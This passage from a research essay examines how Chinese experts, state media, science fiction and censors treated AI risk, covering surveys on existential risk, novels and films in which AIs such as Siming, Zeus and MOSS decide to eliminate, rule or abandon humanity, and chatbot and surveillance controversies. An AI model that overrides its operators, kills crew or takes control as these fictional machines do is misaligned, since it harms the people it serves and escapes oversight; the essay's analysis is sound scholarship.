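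Scholars in this sample were also cautious about domestic subjects. They wrote far more about scandals at Google and Facebook than at Chinese companies, and very little about the state's facial recognition or social credit systems. By contrast, the fear of machines replacing people was a respectable subject for philosophers. Only seven of the 262 articles had an author from the hard sciences.

For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) surveyed specialists from May to July 2021 and received 1,032 valid responses. They defined strong AI as human-level or superhuman AI, conscious or not. About 68 per cent of respondents thought it would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77 per cent thought people should develop it anyway. Support for developing it was lowest, at 64 per cent, among scholars in the humanities and social sciences.

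BAAI, the China Computer Federation and two other national societies invited 63 experts who held academic honours from them to answer a survey. Of the 61 who answered the question on existential risk, 44 (72 per cent) saw such a risk, and of the 62 who answered the question on development, 49 (79 per cent) favoured it. At least 30 experts therefore favoured development despite seeing an existential risk. Respondents who explained their support mentioned productivity, disaster prevention and exploring the universe, and some of those who were worried feared that AI would compete with people for resources.

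The researchers distributed the questionnaire partly through their own WeChat contacts, so the sample was not representative. Many respondents also expected strong AI only after 2050, and a danger that seems decades away is easier to accept. Still, before any official document mentioned human control, national societies that answer to the state had helped ask Chinese scientists whether AI might end humanity. The results came out only in March 2023.

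### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Huang, now chairman of BAAI, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In mid-2025 he claimed that the letter was why GPT-5 had not yet appeared. logogram finds this implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in between. In the same interview Huang said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. This view fits his reply to Zhou better than the pause did, but BAAI has produced little safety research.

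The dispute over where AI is heading also continues in academic journals. In *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, an article in a late 2025 issue of 中国社会科学 (*Social Sciences in China*), Yang Qingfeng of Fudan University rejects the idea that AI will progress smoothly from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence. He argues that the path has breaks, including the point at which AI stops being a tool and becomes an agent. If he is right, experience with tools will be a poor guide to what comes next, which weakens the reassurance that Wang Feiyue and others gave in 2017.

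Zeng has become the most openly alarmed of the group. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that he signed the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction that Gates and Zhang Yaqin signed. He also told the UN Security Council that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", a much more pessimistic view than his earlier talk of symbiosis.

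In 2025 China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. According to MIRI, its leaders include Zeng, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who chaired the expert committee behind the 2019 principles. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. It says the association lacks substantial powers to test models at home. The association's leaders have credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

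## Science fiction and Bilibili videos about AI out of control

Scholars of Chinese literature often argue that science fiction lets writers say what others cannot. Mingwei Song argued in a 2016 essay for the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀 that the novelist Han Song shows realities that mainstream Chinese literature leaves invisible. *A Topology of Hope* (Song 2022) discusses dystopian fiction that challenges ideological orthodoxy. If writers could also use the genre to voice worries about AI, their stories should contain warnings that newspapers of the same years did not print.

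Science fiction had not always been politically safe. During the Party's 1983 campaign against "spiritual pollution", critics attacked it as pseudo-science, and most of the magazines that printed it closed. It recovered but remained obscure. According to Song's 2016 essay, the young writer Fei Dao compared it in 2010 to a lonely army lying in ambush on a plain that nobody watched. That changed when Liu Cixin won a Hugo Award, the genre's best-known international prize, in 2015 and Hao Jingfang won another in 2016. The works below came out after Liu's award, when publishers and officials had good reason to read them.

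### Han Song's hospital

Han Song works as a journalist at Xinhua, the state news agency, according to SA Examiner's *Book review*. The Shanghai Literature and Art Publishing House published his novels *Hospital* in 2016 and *Exorcism* in 2017, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Han Song*, and *Dead Souls* completed the trilogy. The trilogy's hero, Yang Wei, enters a hospital with a mysterious illness and cannot get out. An algorithm called Siming (司命), after the god who decided how long people lived, controls the hospital.

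In *Exorcism*, Yang wakes up decades older on a hospital ship sailing a red sea. Medical robots have replaced the doctors, according to The Portobello Bookshop's *Exorcism*. The AI, Siming, concludes that the world is sick, not the patients, and resolves to eliminate humanity. Yang comes to suspect that people have long been living in a virtual world the AI made. Later, Siming goes out of control and tries to kill itself, according to UCLA's *Making contemporary Chinese fiction accessible to Americans*.

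A machine meant to end disease could reason that without people there would be no disease. This would be a good example of Bostrom's point that a harmless-sounding goal can lead to catastrophe, but Han does not develop the idea as Urban did with the handwriting machine. A reader could finish all three books without learning how a machine might escape control. Berry (2024), who translated the trilogy into English, sometimes wondered whether "an AI program gone haywire" had composed it, and thinks readers should experience it rather than analyse it.

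The difficulty of Han's fiction may have helped him with censors. In *Dead Souls*, the characters cannot agree whether the year is 1976, 2049 or 2066, according to Publishers Weekly. Mao died in 1976, 2049 will be the centenary of the People's Republic, and 2066 will be a hundred years after the Cultural Revolution began. A Chinese reader can read those dates as a comment on history, but an editor would struggle to find a specific sentence to cut.

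Han could be much blunter in non-fiction. SF Encyclopedia describes a 1999 book in which he turned from discussing the genre to attacking modern China as suffocating and repressive. The Chinese edition of *Hospital* may be incomplete. A reviewer for the MCLC Resource Center, a site on Chinese literature, wrote that Berry's translation combines several of Han's drafts and is "even more definitive" than the original. This is not evidence of censorship, since novelists discard drafts for many reasons.

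On 22 December 2017 the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, named AI as the theme of the year's Chinese science fiction and picked out two Chinese novels as worth mentioning. One was *Exorcism*. The newspaper told readers that the novel's AI decides to eliminate humanity, and quoted Song's remark that an invisible truth shows through the novel's hallucinations. The other was Chi Hui's *2030·终点镇* ("2030: Terminus Town"), about a woman who returns to her home town and to her childhood fear of a killer. The AI in that book manipulates people into killing one another, though it also helps them find out the truth. The newspaper praised Chi's treatment of machines controlling people and said such novels responded to the public's "AI anxiety" (AI焦虑症). Five months earlier the State Council had asked the media to build a consensus in favour of AI, but the newspaper's editors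 evidently did not think that recommending these books conflicted with the request.

The same newspaper had printed a story about a disturbing machine on 9 February 2017, before the State Council's plan existed. In "Meiling" (美玲), a man depends on his household robot, who is jealous of his girlfriend. The housekeeping company has just upgraded the robot and changed her name from Meina, but he sees little difference except better cooking. After a quarrel, he goes out to his car and looks up at the fifth-floor window, where she stands with puzzled eyes and a fixed smile. The story ends when he hears glass break. The newspaper printed it with an image from the poster for *Ex Machina*, a British film about a robot that manipulates and abandons a man.

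### Hao Jingfang's ruling machine

Hao Jingfang's 人之彼岸 (*Humanity's Other Shore*) comes closest to combining fiction and argument. Published in November 2017 by CITIC Press, the publisher of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it contains six stories and two essays. The fullest English account of the book is Huang (2024), *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis that compares Hao's machines with Isaac Asimov's robots. Asimov's robots become more and more human, while Hao's machines become less human as they improve over the course of the book, which is arranged roughly in order of how advanced the AI is.

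In the first, "Where Are You", a busy man's company sells a program that imitates its owner's voice and personality along forty dimensions. During a quarrel, the program comforts his girlfriend before he can speak, and she finds it insincere. In "The Problem of Love", a robot butler looks after a family whose father, an AI engineer, has been stabbed. The butler can also join an online community of far more powerful AIs, which the story calls gods and which regard people only as statistics.

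The last stage is Zeus, which governs the Earth in "Humanity's Island". Captain Kai Ke and his crew come home after 120 years and find that everyone has a brain chip that connects them to Zeus and makes them smarter but suppresses emotion. Society is peaceful and people do whatever Zeus tells them. When Kai Ke objects that they have lost their free will, Zeus answers that they never had any. Zeus argues that the physical world may contain randomness, but randomness is not freedom, and a decision is only one of several probable outcomes. Kai Ke leads some people to an island beyond Zeus's reach.

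Zeus's argument does not justify its rule, because even if a good enough computer could predict every choice a person makes, it would not follow that the computer should make those choices instead. The story still clearly shows one half of extreme risk. Nobody dies, but humanity permanently loses control of its future, and almost nobody under Zeus minds. State press articles had usually described the danger as extinction or unemployment, and seldom as a comfortable life under a competent machine.

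The story is also more useful than the executives' reassurances that machines have no desires, because it depicts a machine that is dangerous without feelings. Hao agrees with the executives that computers lack feelings, writing in her essay on how long it will be until superintelligence appears that human emotions are biochemical and that it may be difficult for a purely electronic system to have anything similar. Zeus feels no anger, ambition or self-pity, but it takes over the world because it wants an orderly system and emotional people are hard to predict.

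Hao wrote in her preface that two questions lay behind the essays: whether AI will destroy humanity and how far it will replace human work. But the worry she expressed most strongly was that people would come to believe they were nothing more than their data records, and so grow more like machines, rather than machines growing more like people. Her remedy was education, and the second essay recommends learning to understand other people's feelings, since AI can take over data analysis but not this kind of understanding. Mascara Literary Review's *Chinese Science Fiction Beyond Politics* reports that she also founded WePlan, a project to prepare children for the age of AI. Such education may help a child find work, but it offers no defence against a system like Zeus, which suppresses the feelings she wants children to cultivate.

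Huang also records that Hao worked on a project about AI and employment at the China Development Research Foundation, which has close links to the State Council's own think tank. The state press treated her as a success. On 19 January 2018, China Daily printed Liu (2018), *Virtually brilliant side of sci-fi*, a friendly profile that presented the new book. Hao told the newspaper that her prize-winning story *Folding Beijing* came from noticing that some groups of people never meet others and do not want to know about them. She was more direct in *I Believe in the Individual*, on the English-language site RADII, where she said, "I don't believe in communism or collectivism. I believe in the individual." Kai Ke has a similar belief in freedom, but he is a fictional spaceship captain arguing with a computer, and Chinese editors let him make his case at length.

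### *The Wandering Earth*

Han and Hao had devoted readers, but *The Wandering Earth* (流浪地球) reached a mass audience. The film opened on 5 February 2019, the first day of the Chinese New Year, and Sino-Cinema's *The Wandering Earth (2019)* gives its takings as 4.6 billion yuan, which means roughly 100 million tickets. Cardiff University's *The Wandering Earth* reports that its marketing appealed to national pride, and that the state had long wanted a film industry able to catch up with Hollywood. The state-owned China Film Group co-produced the film. By then the Party's propaganda department oversaw film censorship, so officials had approved the film, including what the ship's computer does in it.

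In the film, the Sun is dying, and a world government has fitted the Earth with engines to push it to another star. As the Earth passes Jupiter, the engines fail and it begins to fall towards the planet. A space station run by a computer called MOSS flies ahead of the Earth. MOSS puts the crew into hibernation and steers the station away, abandoning the Earth. A Chinese astronaut, Liu Peiqiang, wakes up and tries with a Russian colleague to turn the station back, but its defences kill the colleague. Liu destroys MOSS's controls with fire and flies the station into the burning gases of Jupiter, where the explosion pushes the Earth clear.

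Reviewers disagreed about what kind of villain MOSS is. The introduction to *The Wandering Earth* (Liu and Rofel 2020), a collection of essays by scholars and activists, describes MOSS as a "rogue" AI with its own secret agenda. *Chinese Film 'The Wandering Earth' Imagines a Journey to a New Sun*, on Space.com, compares MOSS with HAL, the murderous computer that China Daily had mentioned in its report on Hawking's Beijing speech. But Booker Horror's *The Wandering Earth (2019, Director Frant Gwo)* points out that people programmed MOSS to preserve the station even if the Earth was lost. In the film, MOSS says it has the world government's authority.

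The second reading fits the plot better, and it makes MOSS a good illustration of Russell's warning that people may give machines the wrong objective. The station carries 300,000 human embryos, along with seeds and an archive of civilisation, while 3.5 billion people are alive on Earth. If an embryo counts as much as a living person, sacrificing the station is worthwhile when the chance of saving the Earth is better than 300,000 ÷ 3,500,000,000, or about one in 12,000. But if MOSS's task is only to ensure that some humans survive somewhere, a safe station already achieves that, and MOSS would not risk it for any chance of saving billions of people, even if it agreed with Liu Peiqiang on every fact.

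The film does not pursue this. Laura Trajber Waisbich, writing in Liu and Rofel's collection, takes its message to be that people differ from machines because they have initiative and free will. The astronaut defeats the computer by starting a fire with his dead colleague's vodka, which a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes would presumably have anticipated.

Liu Cixin's 2000 novella, on which the film is loosely based, has no rogue computer. Instead, people stop believing that the Sun will explode, accuse the government of deceiving them, overthrow it and execute its last defenders just before the explosion. The film-makers removed the uprising and added a disobedient computer. They may simply have wanted a villain that an audience could grasp in two hours. But the computer was also safer for a producer who needed a permit, because a mass revolt against a government is the kind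 of event that Chinese censors watch for most closely, and a computer defying its crew is not.

The prequel, *The Wandering Earth 2*, opened in January 2023, three weeks after the period ended and nine months before Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. It went further than the first film. At the end, the computer reveals that it caused several of the story's disasters and has concluded that the best way to preserve human civilisation is to destroy humans. The film grossed more than $600 million worldwide.

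In August 2020 the film administration and the China Association for Science and Technology issued ten measures to support science fiction films. Officials evidently saw the genre as an industry to build up, which makes it a poor example of a hidden channel, although official support also brings supervision.

### What publishers left alone

There is no reliable account of censors cutting or blocking a Chinese novel or film from these years because it showed a machine escaping control. Cuts are hard to see from outside, since writers usually negotiate them privately with editors or make them before an editor asks. Stories that mainland publishers did not print are better evidence of where the limits were.

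Three other works circulated online, but no mainland publisher had released any of them by 2022. In Liu Cixin's *China 2185*, written in 1989, an engineer copies the minds of several dead people, including Mao, into a computer. One of them, an ordinary old man, multiplies himself and founds a digital state that threatens the real one until the government cuts the power. Han Song's "My Fatherland Does Not Dream" describes a government that makes its citizens work in their sleep. *The Fat Years*, by the Hong Kong-raised novelist Chan Koonchung, came out in Hong Kong and Taiwan in 2009. In it, leaders add a drug to the drinking water that keeps people cheerful and forgetful.

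*The Fat Years* and "Humanity's Island" have almost the same plot, in which those in power change people's brains and the people become contented. In Chan's novel the Communist Party does this, and in Hao's story a computer with a Greek name does it in the distant future. Han's two works differ in a similar way, with a government in control in one and an algorithm in the other. *China 2185* is the only one of the three unpublished works in which something like an AI runs out of control, and Mao's presence is reason enough for a publisher to refuse it. Three cases cannot prove a rule, and the unpublished works differ from the others in more than their villains, since Chan also writes about a violent crackdown. Still, the pattern suggests that fiction about rule by a machine was acceptable when fiction about rule by the Party was not.

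Fiction therefore allowed more than newspapers did on the question of who might use AI to rule whom, but not on extinction. Newspapers had already printed Hawking's and Jiang Xiaoyuan's warnings that AI might destroy humanity. They were more careful about rule by AI's users. *Science and Technology Daily* left out Hawking's remark about oppression, though the *People's Tribune* website carried a similar idea. Hao and Han could write whole books about obedience, surveillance and a society that treats everyone as a patient. Fiction protected them, but it also meant that a reader could always take Zeus for only a computer.

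### Bilibili

Chinese internet users also took much of their vocabulary for discussing AI from fiction. People who wrote about AI ethics on WeChat cited Asimov's Three Laws more often than any other set of principles, according to *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021). Zhihu users who feared for humanity tended to mention American films such as *The Matrix*. Bilibili, which had drawn its own Go boards to get round the ban on live coverage of AlphaGo, probably saw similar references to fiction, since its users grew up with Japanese animation.

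Little is recorded about Bilibili's AI videos. Fan groups (字幕组) had long added Chinese subtitles to foreign lectures, series and game footage, but nobody counted the ones that spread through Bilibili by subject. Mao and Shi-Kupfer studied WeChat and Zhihu and left out posts that consisted only of video. In July 2017 Bilibili removed a large part of its foreign films and television series within days, citing copyright, while regulators were tightening their rules on online video. Series about AI would have been removed too, so a series missing today may have been available in 2016.

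The best-documented video is "Deepfake? Human–machine love affairs? Are you ready for the AI era?", from 2020. In it, a journalism student at Tsinghua University who used the name Xiaosu interviewed two young researchers from Megvii, one of China's leading AI start-ups, about the ethics of their field. Mao and Shi-Kupfer call the video popular but don't say how many views it had. They also describe a widely read WeChat article about it, whose author claimed that once Generation Z was discussing AI ethics, a set of perfect rules for governing AI was within reach. Mao and Shi-Kupfer thought this too optimistic.

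Megvii, which makes facial recognition software, was an interesting choice because Weibo users had attacked it over a demonstration video of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions in class. Mao and Shi-Kupfer connect that outcry with the education ministry's later decision to regulate apps in schools. Megvii's researchers therefore had a reason to show that they took ethics seriously, and a student had a reason to ask them about surveillance. The subjects in the title, faked faces and love affairs with software, are closer to "Where Are You", Hao's story about the man whose program speaks for him, than to Zeus or Siming. The title doesn't mention surveillance or machines that escape control.

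## AI topics that censors removed

Chinese readers could follow arguments about machines wiping out humanity, but some other talk about AI disappeared. One of the clearest cases began two weeks after the State Council published its AI plan and involved objectionable remarks produced by AI systems.

### Two chatbots on QQ

In March 2017 Tencent added two chatbots to its messaging app QQ: BabyQ, made by the Beijing firm Turing Robot, and XiaoBing ("Little Bing"), made by Microsoft. They chatted about the weather and horoscopes, but by early August users were also sharing screenshots of political conversations. According to the BBC's *Chinese chatbots shut down after anti-government posts* (2017), when a user wrote "Long live the Communist Party", BabyQ asked whether such a corrupt and incompetent regime could live for ever. It also said that there had to be democracy. When asked about Xi Jinping's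 slogan of the "China dream", XiaoBing replied that its own dream was to move to the United States.

Tencent took both bots off QQ. Reuters' *Chinese chatbots re-educated to answer sensitive questions about the country* (2017) reports that a spokeswoman said outside companies supplied the bots, which were undergoing "adjustments". She gave no reason for the removal. Reuters could not verify the screenshots. The South China Morning Post's reporter Liu, in *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’*, could not establish whether Tencent had censored itself or obeyed an order. Turing Robot said it had not known about the removal. Self-censorship is plausible, since the internet regulator opened an investigation into Tencent that month and a Party congress was due in October.

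On 4 August Reuters tested BabyQ on its developer's website. When Reuters asked several times whether it liked the Party, BabyQ suggested changing the topic. The version of XiaoBing on WeChat, which Tencent had left running, said it was too young to understand Chinese politics and answered a question about Taiwan by asking what the user's dark intentions were.

Neither company appears to have wanted the original answers. China News Service, a state agency, had warned in April that the bots were "extremely unstable and susceptible to attack", and non-state media blamed users who set out to provoke them. The episode has little to do with Bostrom's worry, because although the makers had lost a little control over the bots, the trouble was political embarrassment and they could still switch the bots off. Wang Qingrui, an internet analyst in Beijing, told Reuters that a chatbot now had to learn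 the authorities' rules as well as how to speak.

### Facial recognition and health codes

Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, criticised surveillance technology for years, and censors treated her differently at different times. In October 2019 she published an essay on WeChat opposing a plan to use facial recognition at Beijing subway security checks. She argued that the government in effect holds any personal data that a company holds, and that the people who control it have selfish desires. China Digital Times' *Lao Dongyan* describes the essay as widely shared. The China Project's *Backlash against facial recognition in Beijing* (2019) quotes a translation in which she called the pursuit of security "hysterical" and said it had brought "complete suppression and panic".

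The following month a columnist for Fortune (2019) noted that the government was not censoring debate about at least the commercial use of facial recognition, and added that it could stop the debate if it wanted to. Lao's essay went beyond commercial use, criticizing a public transport system and the state behind it. The next year she led homeowners opposing compulsory face scans at the entrance to their housing estate. In December 2020 Freedom House's *2021 Censorship Predictions, Facial Recognition Pushback, Hong Kong Media Arrests* (2020) reported that public concern about the technology was growing.

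In May 2022 censors deleted one of Lao's Weibo posts. Beijing had linked its transport tickets to the health code, a phone app that people had to show before entering any public place. If the code turned red, they could be barred. Lao wrote that official promises about how the data would be used were not enough without a law. "I'm human, not a zoo animal," she added, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance*. Two days after the deletion she posted again, warning that the code could limit people's movements indefinitely, and tagged the country's highest court. In September, a month before the next Party congress, her account, which had more than 400,000 followers, was empty. Chen, in *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*, could not find out how or why the posts had disappeared,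 and Lao declined to comment, so she may have cleared the account herself.

The health code also caused a scandal that censors allowed people to discuss. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province, whose savings had been frozen since April, tried to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. Their codes turned red, in one case despite a negative test. Weibo hashtags about this drew tens of millions of views, and Hong Kong Free Press' *China Covid pass system allegedly used to block protest* (2022) quotes a user who wrote that "uncontrolled power is too frightening". The state-run *Global Times* called for a strict investigation, and its former editor Hu Xijin called any use of the codes beyond disease control a clear violation, as Sixth Tone reported. Zhengzhou then punished several officials. The next month, about ten depositors in other provinces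 found their codes red again, according to Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*.

Weeks after that outcry, someone offered to sell what they said were police records on a billion Chinese citizens, taken from a database in Shanghai. Some internet users complained that the state collected too much data. Weibo blocked hashtags about the leak, and a WeChat user with 27,000 followers said that the authorities had removed a post about it and summoned its author for police questioning, according to Fortune (2022). National media could blame a few local officials for the misuse of data in Henan, but the leak embarrassed the police and raised the question of why they held so much data.

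### Cameras in the classroom

Criticism of companies that sold AI to schools met less censorship. In late September 2018 a photograph of a Beijing classroom spread on Weibo, with a coloured rectangle around each pupil's face and a label such as "Focused" or "Distracted". Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom* traced it to Hanwang, a Beijing firm. Its camera photographed the class once a second, and software identified each pupil and sorted their behaviour into five types, such as listening, writing or sleeping. Parents could see the resulting weekly score on their phones. The school had not told its 3,300 pupils. A Weibo hashtag, "Thank God I graduated already", passed 23 million views, and users compared the system to Orwell's *1984*. Zhihu comments on a similar system in Hangzhou were uniformly critical.

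These posts touched on government policy as well as a company. The State Council's plan had called for "intelligent education", and Hanwang's manager said public money was paying for installation. One Zhihu user pointed out that the whole country was advocating intelligent education and guessed that a principal wanted to add to his career achievements. Sixth Tone could still quote all this months later.

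A second uproar came a year later over Megvii, the facial recognition company whose researchers appeared in the Bilibili video on AI ethics. Mao and Shi-Kupfer date it to 2018, the year of the first uproar, and describe a demonstration video, but news reports from the first days of September 2019 describe a photograph of a demonstration. Zhao (2019), in *AI Startup Megvii Gets Knuckles Rapped over Class Monitoring Demo*, reports that the film blogger Chu Hanchen accused the company of taking away the feelings of hundreds of millions of teenagers. Zhishifenzi, the magazine that had published Hawking's Beijing speech, reposted Chu's comment. Megvii, which had applied to list its shares in Hong Kong the week before, replied on Weibo that the picture only illustrated a product and turned off comments under its statement.

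On 5 September the education ministry's head of science and technology, Lei Chaozi, promised to limit facial recognition in schools. Global Times' *Top education authority pledges to limit use of facial recognition systems* (2019) adds that on the same day the ministry and other ministries issued guidelines requiring firms to get a guardian's consent before collecting a child's data. Mao and Shi-Kupfer present the ministry's rules on educational apps as a response to the backlash. The corrected dates make that doubtful, since several ministries are unlikely to have agreed on a document within a week. The backlash more likely explains why Lei spoke about facial recognition that day.

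One report on the subject did disappear. In August 2019 the Shanghai news site The Paper described a primary school that used AI to check whether children paid attention and greeted their teachers. The school called the story false, and it had been removed by the time Cao, Zhao and Xu (2019) published *School software sparks privacy worries*. They do not say who removed it. A complaint from the school would be enough to explain the removal, since a site that can be punished for false news has little reason to resist one.

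### Riders and their algorithm

"Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System" was the most influential Chinese article of the period about algorithms controlling people's lives. The state-owned magazine *Renwu* ("People") published it on 8 September 2020, after six months of research on couriers who deliver meals for Meituan and its rival Ele.me. *Renwu* belongs to the People's Publishing House, which mainly prints political books. Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about Chinese capitalism, translated the article and counted 3.16 million views of the original link on Weibo alone.

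Both companies used software to assign orders, plan routes and set deadlines. A manager at a Meituan delivery station told *Renwu* that the time limit for three kilometres fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. Riders who missed the deadline lost pay, so they jumped red lights and rode against the traffic. The software then learned from their faster trips and tightened the deadlines again. Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes this cycle as riders racing the machine. In Shanghai, couriers were involved in 325 road accidents in the first half of 2019, which killed five people.

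The delivery software came closer to Stuart Russell's warning about wrong objectives than anything else the Chinese press reported as already happening. It was designed to shorten delivery times, and nobody had given enough weight to the riders' safety. But the companies still controlled it. An Ele.me supervisor admitted that staff sometimes overrode the system and made conditions harder, and managers could have lengthened the deadlines at any time.

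Within a day, Ele.me and Meituan made small changes. Ele.me let customers offer their rider five or ten extra minutes, which many people saw as shifting the blame to customers, and Meituan promised riders an eight-minute margin. Caixin Global's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reports that Meituan explained part of its method for setting delivery times to the public a year later. On 10 November 2020 the Cyberspace Administration urged technology companies not to make consumers "prisoners to algorithms", which Chuang thought echoed the article. If so, officials were following a public discussion, the reverse of what the cue-following hypothesis predicts. The article also suited officials because the government was tightening its hold on the same companies. A week before the Cyberspace Administration's statement, the Shanghai Stock Exchange had suspended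 the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, after Jack Ma had criticised regulators in a speech.

Unlike the September article, *Renwu*'s March 2020 interview with Ai Fen disappeared within hours. Ai was one of the first doctors in Wuhan to share information about the new coronavirus, and her hospital had told her to keep quiet. Readers passed the interview on with emoji in place of characters or with the words in reverse order. The magazine had the same owner in September, but its article that month showed two private companies endangering their workers rather than officials hiding an epidemic.

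Chen Guojiang, a Beijing courier known online as Mengzhu, criticised the same system on the video app Douyin, telling his followers that delivery workers were "humans too, not robots". He also ran a shelter for new couriers and called for joint action to raise pay. Police held him for almost a month in 2019 for planning a strike, and detained him again on 25 February 2021. NPR's *He Tried To Organize Workers In China's Gig Economy* (2021) reports that his accounts were deleted, and that when supporters raised about $20,000 for his lawyers, security agents warned them off. Several Chinese outlets covered his detention, but censors had blocked or deleted their reports by the start of March, according to Labor Notes' *China*. The CECC, a United States congressional commission, thinks the authorities released him in January 2022 (*Worker Rights*, 2022).

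### Looking for an order against talk of extinction

None of these removals concerned machines escaping control. Three web searches for leaked censorship directives were run in English, one about AI threat and superintelligence, one about AlphaGo and one about facial recognition. They found only one order on AI, a ban on live coverage of Ke Jie's match, which Quartz reported at the time. The research did not include browsing the China Digital Times archive itself, searching in Chinese, or checking studies of deleted posts.

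They also left out Xinjiang, where deletions would be most likely. In November 2020 the surveillance research group IPVM revealed that the camera maker Dahua had written code to recognise Uighur faces. If Chinese users discussed this, censors had strong reason to delete the posts, but there is no evidence here of whether they did.

Finding no leaked order against talk of superintelligence is only weak evidence that censors issued none. Freedom House describes the authorities as issuing orders almost daily. If they issued one a day, the 43 that leaked in 2017 were about 12 per cent of the total, compared with 47 per cent in 2013 and 2014. On this rough estimate, a single order about superintelligence in 2017 would have had an 88 per cent chance of staying secret. Someone who thought it equally likely that there was one such order or none should therefore lower their estimate that there was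 one only from 50 to 47 per cent. At the earlier rate of leaks, it would fall to 35 per cent. A sustained campaign would be harder to hide, and the chance that none of ten orders leaked would be about 0.88^10, or 28 per cent.

Even these figures are generous, because they assume that a search would find any leaked order and that leaks are random. Samuel Wade of China Digital Times notes that insiders may leak whatever they consider interesting or important enough to justify the risk. An editor might find an order about robots curious enough to share or too trivial to leak. Many orders also arrive by telephone. China Digital Times has a version of one such call from April 2017, the third about the exiled billionaire Guo Wengui, which warns websites of serious consequences if inspectors trace any lapse to them. Sometimes a large batch comes out long afterwards. The orders in China Digital Times'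 *Minitrue Plus Five* (2025) date from the first months of the pandemic but became public between September and December 2020. One forbade retrospective reports marking a month of lockdown in Wuhan unless they were centrally arranged.

Censorship orders usually respond to an event that journalists are about to cover. An essay on superintelligence rarely prompts one, and a platform could delete the essay without an order. Researchers can count deleted posts only if someone copied them first, as the University of Hong Kong's Weiboscope project did with posts on Weibo. Searching its records for 超级智能 (superintelligence) and 人工智能威胁论 (AI threat theory) would be a much better test of whether posts on the subject were removed than looking for leaked orders. But it would not detect posts that software had shown to fewer people without deleting them. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its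 AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that recommendation systems have had to "actively spread positive energy" since 2022, which could reduce the reach of posts that forecast human extinction.

The better evidence against a general ban is how much material reached the public, including Hawking's speech and the film in which a ship's computer abandons the Earth. Editors at state newspapers would not have printed so much about the subject if they had a standing order to avoid it.

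### Which criticism censors stopped

The AI cases don't perfectly fit either of two explanations of Chinese censorship. Gary King and his colleagues argued in 2013 that censors mainly remove posts that could bring people together offline, but tolerate much criticism of the government. A simpler view is that censors remove any criticism of the state.

| Date | Subject | Main target | Link to collective action | Result |
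|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Chatbots' political answers | Communist Party | None | Tencent withdrew them |
| September 2018 | Hanwang's classroom cameras | Company and schools | None | Criticism stayed up |
| September 2019 | Megvii's classroom software | Company | None | Criticism stayed up; ministry promised limits |
| October 2019 | Lao's essay on subway face scans | Beijing authorities | None | Spread widely |
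| September 2020 | *Renwu* on delivery riders | Companies | Weak; some riders were striking | Spread widely; companies gave riders more time |
| February 2021 | Chen's organising of riders | Companies | Strong | Police detained him; his accounts vanished |
| May 2022 | Lao's post on pandemic data | Beijing authorities | Weak; lockdown anger was high | Censors deleted it |
| June 2022 | Red codes for bank customers | Local officials | Strong; depositors were protesting | Spread widely; Zhengzhou punished officials |
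| July 2022 | Leak of police records | Police | None | Weibo blocked hashtags |

Chen's case fits King's account well, because his complaints resembled *Renwu*'s and the main difference was that he organised people. The 2022 cases fit it badly. Posts supporting the depositors trended even though the depositors were trying to protest, while censors suppressed the police leak, which gave nobody a reason to gather. The simpler view doesn't explain the depositor posts either, or Lao's 2019 essay.

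Whether censors removed a post seems to have depended on which part of the state it embarrassed and when. They tolerated more criticism of companies, schools and, once national newspapers had joined in, local officials than of the Party, the police or, in the year of a Party congress, Xi's zero-Covid policy. Lao's two texts are the clearest example. She objected to the state's collection of data in both, but by 2022 that collection was part of the policy Xi had staked his authority on. The sample is small and leans towards famous cases, because it cannot include deletions that nobody noticed.

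A warning about superintelligence embarrasses no one in this sense, so this explanation, like King's, can account for censors ignoring such warnings without assuming that they approved of them. The deletion of a purely speculative essay about extinction would count against the explanation, but nobody has reported one. The explanation also implies that censors would have objected to a writer who described the Party controlling a dangerous AI. Science and Technology Daily's omission of Hawking's remark about oppression fits this, if the omission was deliberate.

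### After 2022

Censors have continued to remove criticism of surveillance. In July 2024 the police ministry and the Cyberspace Administration proposed a national digital identity for use online, which involved a face scan, and invited public comments for a month. Censors removed criticism of the proposal, according to Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky had argued that censors tolerate criticism of policies on which the government is consulting, but in this case they did not.

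In 2017 Tencent had to withdraw two chatbots that departed from the official line. Since 2023 formal rules have required companies that offer generative AI to uphold "Socialist Core Values" and train their models on lawful data, which Global Voices takes to exclude anything censored. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers asked three chatbots, including Baidu's and Alibaba's, identical questions in Chinese. All three kept strictly to the official line on China's political system, even though the testers' accounts were set to New York.

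Companies and officials now also use AI to censor people. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system that spans public and private bodies and relies on powerful models. *The party's AI* (Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025) describes the institute's tests of how Chinese models respond to politically sensitive images, and uses the phrase "AI safety as political control" for the official ideology behind such systems. A safe model in that sense does not repeat BabyQ's answers. The tests focused on subjects the authorities consider sensitive, so they give little evidence of whether such a model will discuss human extinction.

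## How much of the talk was about jobs, competition and extinction

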